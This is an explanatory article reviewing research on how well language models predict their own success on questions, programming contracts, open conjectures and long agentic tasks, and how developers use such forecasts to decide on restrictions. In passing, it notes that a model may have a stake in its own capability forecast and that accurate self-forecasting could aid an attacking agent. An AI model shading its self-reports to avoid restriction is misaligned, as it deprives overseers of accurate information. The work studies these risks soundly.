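# The reliability of AI systems' predictions of their own latent and future capabilities

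## What does it mean for an AI system to predict its own capabilities, and how is such a prediction scored?

A user can ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, whether it would get a programming problem right, what it could do with a web browser, or how much better next year's version will be. The answer is a self-forecast, the system's stated prediction of its own performance on something it has not yet done. Researchers have scored such forecasts since at least 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to estimate the chance that they would answer a question correctly. Most of the evidence since then concerns questions and fairly short tasks, because researchers can check those quickly.

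Self-forecasts are most useful to people who must decide whether to restrict a system, which means limiting its training, deployment, access or tools because of what it can do or may soon do. OpenAI made such a decision on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to measured capabilities. A model is at that level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI tightened network and tool access for its more capable models and paused internal work on Astra that did not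 yet meet the stricter rules. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further evaluations had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning about a drawback of restriction, that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop it.

OpenAI said it based its August decision on internal evaluations and expert assessments, both of which take time and skilled people. Asking Astra would have taken almost no time or labor, which is the main attraction of self-forecasts. But the answer might not have been useful, not least because the system may have a stake in it.

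Advance warning matters more as developers move towards fixed capability thresholds. If a safeguard must be ready before a system crosses a threshold, developers have to start building it earlier, based on a prediction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a system of checkpoints. A model that reaches a defined capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could go further, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something similar for superintelligent systems, with safeguards in place before a system crosses each successive threshold.

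### Present tasks, latent capability, future capability

"What will this system be able to do?" covers at least three questions, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The easiest prediction to study is whether a system will succeed at a task it has been given but has not yet tried. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed a model each of 1,140 Python programming problems and asked for the percentage chance that it would solve the problem in a single attempt. Separately, they had the model write each program and checked whether it worked. A probability given before the attempt is called in-advance confidence. It differs from after-the-fact confidence, which a model gives once it has produced an answer and which has a much larger literature.

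Many recent models reason at length before they reply, so they could solve the problem first and then report on the solution instead of predicting whether they can solve it. Barkan and colleagues set the hidden reasoning budget to zero to prevent this. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) uses a prompt in which the model must give a whole number from 0 to 100 and is warned, "If you start solving the problem, you are failing the task." Under the same prompt, the model's attempt is limited to one try, alone, with no tools and no self-correction. Nobody could score the forecast without such conditions, because the same model might fail in one try and succeed in five.

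Evaluators can check a prediction by having the model attempt the task, preferably many times. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so the quantity to predict is a success rate. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the value the forecast should match. A high success rate does not always show knowledge. If the question is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks a number at random will be right about three times in four.

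Latent capability is something a system could do under better prompting, tools, sampling or training, but has not shown. OpenAI's September finding that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access" is a claim of this kind. Kadavath and colleagues provide an earlier, simpler example with numbers. They asked a model with 52 billion parameters which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. An extra output, which they had trained to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly, gave 18%. When they placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. But the model already had the article, so the 78% is a forecast about a present task with better materials. A forecast of latent capability would have started from the question alone and predicted how well the model would do if given the article.

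Settling a claim about latent capability requires elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a system is capable of. If a system succeeds after a week of better prompts and tools, the capability was there. If it fails, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have missed a prompt that would have worked. One success can therefore confirm a forecast that a system can do a task with the right tools, but failed attempts can't conclusively confirm a forecast that no tools would be enough, because a later attempt might succeed.

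Future capability is what a later version or successor of the system will be able to do. Anthropic has already acted on a human forecast of this kind. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he wrote that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could become "capable of it in the near future". Claude, Anthropic's model, would make the corresponding self-forecast by predicting when a later Claude will be able to build its successor without human intervention.

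A forecast about a future model can be scored only by waiting, which is a poor test. The result comes after the decision that the forecast was supposed to inform. Results are also few, because a developer releases only a handful of major models a year, whereas a researcher can score a thousand forecasts about Python problems in an afternoon. And the outcome depends on what people do in the meantime. For example, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, so an October forecast of what its newest model would be able to do at the new year could have been wrong without any misjudgement about AI. A forecast that leads to a restriction may even become impossible to test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back", and if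 they do hold it back, nobody finds out what it would have become.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects the next token from that distribution. When a user asks for its chance of success, the model writes "85%" by this same process, and nothing in the process forces the 85 to agree with any quantity inside the model. In particular, the stated 85% is different from the probability the model gave to the token "85". The model may have been nearly certain to write "85", or almost as likely to write "60", and the reader sees the same number either way.

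Researchers with access to a model's internals have other ways to get a self-forecast. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network and trained it on the model's record of right and wrong answers. They also considered having the model state its confidence in words, in steps of ten percentage points, but early trials did not bring the gains they had hoped for. Most people who want a self-forecast today use a commercial system and can only read what it writes.

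*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model produces a confidence rating. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which answered trivia questions and rated its confidence in its answers. The researchers took the model's internal state at the position just after the answer in a low-confidence case and transplanted it into a high-confidence case. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. Together with several related interventions, this suggests that the model assesses its answer while producing it, stores the assessment just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The stored state also explained a good deal of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

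That is encouraging for confidence stated after answering, but a self-forecast is made before there is an answer to assess. Kumaran and colleagues tried to shift the model's confidence by intervening at the last position before the answer began, and the confidence did not change. A forecast made in advance therefore probably relies on a different mechanism, or not on this one alone. A model's stated confidence may also leave out useful information that the model has computed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, notes that the spread of a model's token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does.

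A good self-forecast could draw on internal signals of this sort or on a record of past results. Barkan and colleagues tested the use of past results in a second experiment, in which a model was offered nine programming contracts in sequence. Each paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a faulty one, and the model could decline. All the earlier offers, decisions and outcomes stayed in view. A model's training data also contains a great deal about AI systems and which tasks are hard for them, so it could answer from that general knowledge without using any information about itself.

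A system's forecast about itself may be accurate and still give no reason to ask that system in particular, because it might rest only on how hard the question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish "how hard is this question in general?" from "do I know the answer to this?" Only the second calls for privileged access, meaning knowledge a system has of itself that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. Researchers can test for privileged access by comparing the system's forecast with one made without asking the system about itself. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* describes one version, in which two other models estimate the chance that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b will solve a problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) uses a subtler control, in which the same model answers each question twice, once about itself and once about "capable AI agents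 in general". If the general answer predicts the model's results equally well, asking the model about itself has not improved the forecast.

The usefulness of each source depends on what the system is predicting. Internal signals come from the current network, so they are informative about a successor only to the extent that the successor resembles it. A past record covers only what the system has done with the prompts and tools it had. Predictions of future capability may have to rely mostly on general knowledge.

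### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a model states its chance of success on ten tasks and then attempts them. It succeeds on three, for which it had stated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It fails on seven, for which it had stated 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Sorted by stated probability, the results look like this:

| Stated probability | Tasks | Successes | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
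| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of success. Of the tasks to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 0.8, about 80% should succeed, and here one in three did. Every row of the table falls short of its stated level. (Groups of two or three tasks prove very little, of course, and real studies use hundreds.)

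Overconfidence is the mean predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. The ten forecasts have a mean of 0.73 and the actual success rate is 0.30, so the overconfidence is 0.43. Models are generally overconfident. A difference of zero would not prove good calibration, since forecasts that are too high on some tasks and too low on others can cancel out.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures, regardless of how high or low the forecasts are overall. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Three successes and seven failures make 21 pairs. The success with a forecast of 0.9 ranks above six failures and ties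 with one, which gives 6.5 points. The success at 0.8 ranks above four and ties with two, for 5 points, and the success at 0.7 ranks above three and ties with one, for 3.5. The total is 15 points out of 21, so the AUROC is about 0.71.

The Brier score depends on both level and ranking. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The squared differences total 0.14 for the three successes and 3.55 for the seven failures, so the score is 3.69/10, or 0.369.

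That figure needs a baseline for comparison. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on any set of tasks, and one who always says 0.30 scores 0.21 on this set. Both beat the model. The constant 0.30 forecast is perfectly calibrated here, but it is useless for choosing between tasks because it gives them all the same probability, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Each set of tasks needs its own baseline, because the score to beat depends on how hard the tasks are. If only 2% of attempts succeed, a forecaster who always says 0.02 gets a Brier score of about 0.02 without knowing anything about the individual tasks.

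The model in the example ranks tasks usefully, but the probabilities it states are misleading. Its three lowest forecasts all went to tasks it failed, so a tester short of time could have skipped those tasks without missing a success. But under the contract terms that Barkan and colleagues used, an agent that cares only about expected profit should accept any task with a chance of success above 0.5. Using these forecasts, it would accept nine contracts, win three, lose six and end up $3 down, whereas it would have lost nothing by declining them all. Barkan and colleagues found much the same problem in real models, whose choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but poor because those probabilities were too high. A restriction decision based on a threshold has the same weakness, because it depends on how high the forecasts are and not just on how they rank the tasks.

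In measured data too, predictions can rank questions well while the predicted probabilities are wrong, sometimes by being too low. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their extra output only on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic, it reached an excellent AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194. Training it on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. Most of the original error was therefore in the predicted probabilities, which were mostly too low on unfamiliar kinds of task.

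The levels of the forecasts are in principle easier to correct than their order. Subtracting 0.43 from each of the ten forecasts leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.71, but the Brier score drops from 0.369 to 0.184, which is better than the score for a constant forecast of 0.30. However, the 0.43 was calculated from the outcomes. For present tasks, a tester can run a sample, measure the overconfidence and apply the correction to the rest. For latent capability, a failure in such a sample may not show that the capability is absent, and for future capability there is no sample yet. Correcting those forecasts therefore means using the figure from present tasks and assuming that it still applies.

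## Can a model tell which questions and short tasks it will get right?

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that calibration often fails to carry over from one kind of task to another. They trained an extra output that uses only the question to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

The training data came from the model's 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A question that the model got right 20 times went into the data as 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". If the model gives "I know" a probability of p, each "I know" copy adds −ln p to the training loss and each "I don't know" copy adds −ln(1 − p). The total, −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = 2/3, the model's actual success rate on that question. The model therefore minimizes its loss by reporting how often it succeeds, even on questions it gets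 right only some of the time.

The 52-billion-parameter model learned to predict well which trivia questions it would get right. On questions held back from training, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151, and its estimates were very well calibrated. Of the four model sizes trained, the smallest, at 800 million parameters, had the largest calibration errors. Larger models were also generally better at ranking questions of kinds not covered in training.

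But even the largest model did much worse on those unfamiliar kinds. The table compares a version trained only on trivia with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Kind of task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, wider training | Brier, trivia only | Brier, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
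| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On story completion, the model trained only on trivia gave low estimates to everything. Its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always estimating 0.5.

This loss matters more than the good result on trivia to anyone considering a restriction, because forecasts are most valuable for kinds of tasks that nobody has tested yet. The errors were mostly underestimates, so a developer who asked such a model about an unfamiliar and dangerous task might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do it.

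### Programming problems

Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) for forecasts on the Python problems, which come from a public set called BigCodeBench. They gave the models no special training. The prompt encouraged care by warning the model that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake", but it did not mention overconfidence.

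Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the problems better than chance. To see whether more capable models are better at forecasting, the researchers ordered the models in each family by a composite score on several standard tests. Only the Claude family improved along that order, while the Llama and GPT families showed no trend. Claude's overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks the problems, seemed to rise. Even so, most Claude models ranked problems less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

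So the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues found does not hold for models in general. Their four models shared an architecture and training setup, whereas successive commercial models differ in much more than size. One difference that may matter is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

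Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning, which they describe as a significant limitation. Several of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.1, normally reason before they answer, but here they had to make the forecast and write the program without reasoning first. The results therefore describe a model's immediate impression of a problem, and a model allowed to reason might forecast better. Their third experiment avoids this limitation by using tasks too long to solve in hidden reasoning.

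### Nine contracts

The contract experiment measured how much overconfidence costs when failure loses money. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from two pools of BigCodeBench problems, 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each trial was a run of nine contracts, and there are 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems. Every model went through each sequence once, so exactly half of the contracts across these trials were solvable.

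Suppose half the contracts are solvable, and a model accepts a share h of those and a share f of the rest. If it gains a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure, its expected profit per contract offered is (h − f)/2 dollars. A model that knew exactly what it could do would have h = 1 and f = 0, and would earn $0.50 per contract. A model that accepted everything would earn nothing, because its losses would cancel its gains. Declining everything or deciding by coin toss would also earn nothing on average. Accepting fewer contracts therefore helps only if the model mostly drops ones it would have failed.

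Some models learned to do this from the outcomes they had seen. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the contracts, which is the ideal rate, and its profit rose. Profits also rose strongly for the other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and kept earning roughly nothing. More capable models usually did better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

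The successful models barely improved at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, and the others' rose only slightly. They earned more because they accepted fewer contracts. For example, a model that accepts 98% of solvable contracts and 85% of unsolvable ones would earn 6.5 cents a contract. If it kept the same ranking of problems but accepted only contracts with a higher forecast of success, it might take 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 20 cents.

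The forecasts moved less than the decisions did. Every model's average forecast stayed above 0.5 even though half of the contracts were unsolvable. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. They looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's choices, and found that the models quite consistently accepted contracts above it and declined those below it. A model is indifferent between accepting and declining at its cut-off, so the cut-off measures how heavily it weighs losses against gains. For example, a model that accepts only above 0.8 weighs a lost dollar four times as heavily as a gained one. All the models were risk averse to some degree. This partly made up for their overconfidence, since a cautious cut-off applied to inflated forecasts can lead to sensible choices.

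The experiment favoured the models in two ways. The instructions told them to treat any contract they had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence, so they did not have to infer this themselves, though GPT 4.1 had the same instructions and barely reacted. The pools also left out every problem that some models solve and others fail, so general knowledge of what is hard for language models could be enough to do well.

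### Choosing when to answer

Researchers might learn more from a model's choices than from its stated forecasts if the choices can improve while the forecasts barely change. An interim report on the forum LessWrong, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going*, studies these choices with a "Delegate Game". A model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. The researchers had already asked the model all the questions, so they knew which ones it could answer.

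On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, eight of eleven models raised the team's score above chance by delegating. On SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers, only two did. Much of the gap came from badly placed cut-offs, with some models delegating far too often and others too rarely. The researchers then measured the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right earlier, where 1 is perfect self-knowledge and 0 is none. Here the gap between the question sets shrank and most models did better than chance on every set, but no score was higher than 0.32. Even these scores may overstate self-knowledge, because a model can also use surface cues such as the length of the question.

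### Predicting difficulty and refusals

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models only for a ranking, which removed the need for a cut-off. Each of 15 models sorted 250 groups of four questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from easiest to hardest for itself, then answered every question. The researchers counted questions the model got wrong as harder than those it got right, and broke ties by the number of tokens it had used. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

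Models trained to reason did no better at this. They averaged 68.3%, against 68.7% for comparable models without reasoning, although they answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%). However, if a model answers 88% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get both questions right or both wrong in about four pairs out of five. The test orders those pairs by token count. For strong models, it therefore mostly measures how well they can predict the length of their answers, and it may understate how well they can predict success.

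Ezra and colleagues also asked the models whether they would answer about 1,000 requests, some legitimate and some that models are supposed to refuse. In separate sessions, each model responded to the request and then judged whether its response had provided an answer. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted its own behaviour best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, well below chance. For nearly all the models, most errors were cases where the model predicted a refusal but then, by its own later judgement, answered. These predictions concern willingness more than ability, but the results show that a model can be badly wrong when it says it would decline a request.

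In a final test, each model had to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and supply the correct answer. Nearly all wrote questions that they could answer easily. A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France, and said that it might pick Berlin by mistake. The task is odd because a model that can supply the answer will usually also get the question right. The researchers point out that a model could get round this by, for example, multiplying primes to make a large number and then asking for digits of its prime factors. No model found a workaround, and none replied that the task was impossible.

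### How people compare

Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison because paying people to attempt so many programming problems would have cost too much. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, used a cheaper task based on the drawing game Pictionary. In their study, 164 people saw five practice sketches, were told the answers, and then predicted how many of the next 20 they would identify. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did the same task 30 times. Afterwards, both the people and the models estimated how many they had identified.

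| | Predicted before | Actually correct | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

Before the task, people and ChatGPT were overconfident by almost the same small amount. Individual forecasts were further off, by an average of 2.95 sketches for people and 1.47 for ChatGPT. After the task, people's estimates became more accurate and both models' became less accurate. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash gives the example of a person who predicts 18 correct answers, gets 15, and afterwards will typically estimate about 16.

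ChatGPT's good forecast probably does not reflect self-knowledge. Language models seem to guess somewhere between 10 and 13 for a game like this, and that happened to be close to ChatGPT's actual score. Gemini could hardly do the task, yet it predicted that it would get half of the next 20 sketches. If the practice sketches were about as hard as the rest, it made that prediction after missing all five of them in most of its runs. The study is also limited to models from the first half of 2024. Each participant gave a single forecast for the whole round, so the study cannot show whether people are better than models at predicting which particular sketches they will recognise.

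Some newer models have done well on a related test. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores among the models, both 0.103 (lower is better). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and stating 25%. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, which is arguably the most impressive result, though it comes from only one person. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, and stating 70.5% every time would have scored about 0.21, so the individual ratings halved the error. Gemini got 82.7% right, so a constant forecast would already have scored 0.14, and its individual ratings reduced the error by less.

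The models gave these ratings along with their answers, so the ratings are not forecasts. A model that gets a question right in six tries out of ten should give a 60% chance of success in advance. Once it has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal rating is close to 100% or 0%. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this difference between confidence in a single response and confidence in the capability to solve the problem. ChatGPT's Pictionary estimates were good for one kind of confidence and poor for the other, so a good score on ConfidenceBench is weak evidence that the same model forecasts well.

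### Kinds of task that training did not cover

Kadavath and colleagues found that changing the P(IK) training data can reverse the direction of a model's forecasting errors on unfamiliar tasks. After training on trivia alone, the model mostly underestimated its chances on school mathematics problems, but after training on four kinds of task, none of them school mathematics, it overestimated them. The ranking and the Brier score both improved, yet a correction fitted to the earlier version would have made the later version's forecasts worse. The researchers knew that the P(IK) training had not included school mathematics because they chose the data themselves, whereas outsiders can rarely check which kinds of task a commercial model has trained on.

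On these unfamiliar problems, the P(IK) estimates generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a worked solution, and fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. Incorrect solutions also raised the estimates somewhat, which suggests that the estimates depended partly on whether a hint looked helpful.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model both to answer and to judge beforehand whether it will succeed, and notes that this training may change the ability it is judging. If it does, the trained model's forecasts would have to be checked against its new abilities.

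Open research problems are perhaps the closest thing to unfamiliar tasks for a current model, because there are no solutions for it to have learned. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies differential equations to the study of curved spaces. They told the model to include only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. It then worked on them for up to three weeks, with web search, computation and many copies running in parallel. These attempts were much longer than any programming contract. The researchers removed 13 conjectures, mostly because they turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, and the researchers had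 the proofs checked by computer.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The mean forecast was 0.617, but the success rate was 0.103. The AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts had some value for ranking the conjectures, though this figure rests on fewer than nine independent successes because several of the solved problems were linked and were solved by the same argument. The forecasts were too high by 0.51 on average, which accounts for about three quarters of the Brier score of 0.351. Subtracting 0.51 from every forecast would lower the score to about 0.087, only slightly better than the 0.093 from forecasting 10% for every conjecture.

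Part of the excess probably comes from letting the model choose the conjectures. It kept the ones it thought most solvable out of the many open in the field, and a list chosen this way will contain a disproportionate number whose solvability it overestimated. Even a forecaster whose errors averaged out over the whole field would look overconfident on such a list.

Task difficulty may explain much of the rest. If a model's forecasts respond too weakly to how hard a task is, they will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues which found that language models' confidence is less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Overconfidence would then depend on the tasks as much as on the model, and the measured values do range from 0.04 for ChatGPT's Pictionary forecasts to 0.46 for Gemini's and 0.51 for the conjectures. To correct a forecast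 about an untried kind of task, a tester would need to know roughly how hard that task is for the model, which is most of what the forecast was meant to estimate.

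## Can an agent forecast its success on long tasks?

The capabilities that lead developers to restrict a system usually take many steps. To carry out a cyberattack from a high-level goal, as in OpenAI's definition of the Critical level, a model has to find a weakness, exploit it and keep going as the target responds. It does this as an agent, meaning that software lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next action.

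Small misjudgements about single steps can add up to a large one about the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any of them fails. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task 61% of the time, but one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish only 22% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their success rates may not fall this steeply. But a forecaster then has to estimate how often the agent will recover as well as how often it will err, and a quick look at the task gives little information about either rate.

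Good forecasting could make an agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed action in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict which actions will fail is more useful to an attacker.

Researchers have mostly studied agents' forecasts of their success on long tasks in software engineering, where automatic tests can check whether the agent succeeded. The evidence therefore concerns harmless, present-day tasks.

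### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult programming tasks in existing software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files, and an attempt could take about 15 minutes. Another copy of the same model, acting as a separate agent, estimated the chance of success. Before the work, this second agent could read the task and the project's code but couldn't run or change anything. After the work, it could also see the finished code changes.

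| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate before | AUROC before | Mean estimate after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

The Brier scores for these estimates range from 0.33 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The estimates were also weak at ranking successes above failures, though this result is uncertain because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For estimates made before starting the work, the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so even the two best results are barely distinguishable from guessing.

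Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Overestimating is the safer error when an ability is dangerous, but if a model gives high estimates for nearly every task, they are little help in deciding which abilities to restrict.

Asking other models for a second opinion would not have helped. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same result, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right.

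All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information, but none of the individual differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the coding agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. After reading the patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

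A model might also overrate a patch because it favours its own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

### Changes in confidence during the work

An agent that could tell when an attempt was going wrong would be useful even if its first forecast was poor. Kaddour and colleagues therefore also collected estimates of success when the coding agent had taken a quarter, half and three quarters of its steps. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, then to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

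The drops in confidence did not separate failures from successes. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more on tasks it solved (by 0.46) than on tasks it failed (by 0.38). GPT's overconfidence shrank from 32 points to 12, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both the first and the last checkpoint. Stopping every run in which confidence was falling would have ended good runs about as readily as bad ones. Gemini's AUROC did rise, from 0.49 to 0.64, but the size of its drop in confidence was not significantly related to the outcome.

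Barkan and colleagues asked for estimates much more often, and they asked the agent doing the task. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks in existing projects. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or some code, and after every call it estimated its chance of eventually solving the task. The researchers told the agent that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, not its success.

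Every model was overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after the first call, although the researchers had expected the models to improve as they got to know each task.

In the Sonnet models, confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their confidence therefore got better at ranking solved tasks above failed ones in the early steps. Later, as confidence on the failing runs caught up, the ranking became worse than it had been at the start. An estimate taken a few steps into the work would have been more useful than one taken near the end. For several Sonnet models, the ranking improved significantly again when the researchers asked them to reflect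 on what they had submitted.

Four of the ten models were reasoning models, and they did no better than the others on overconfidence or ranking. They could use hidden reasoning here, unlike in the experiments with short Python problems, although the two Claude models had a fairly small limit of 4,096 tokens.

Claude's confidence fell in one study and rose in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in whether the forecaster was the agent doing the task. A separate agent reading unfinished work may notice what is missing, while an agent in the middle of a task may take each completed step as progress. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. In both studies, though, changes in confidence during the work predicted the outcome poorly.

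### Looking for bugs, and simple recalibration

Kaddour and colleagues tried to make the final review more sceptical by telling the estimating agent to look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the probability that a patch was correct. One patch, which failed, was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer, which was asked whether the patch was correct, gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

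On average, the new prompt lowered overconfidence from 39 points to 26 for GPT, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude. However, any instruction that lowers a model's estimates will reduce overconfidence when most attempts fail. To find out whether the prompt also helped the models tell good patches from bad ones, the researchers compared how far it lowered the estimates for each.

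| Model | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

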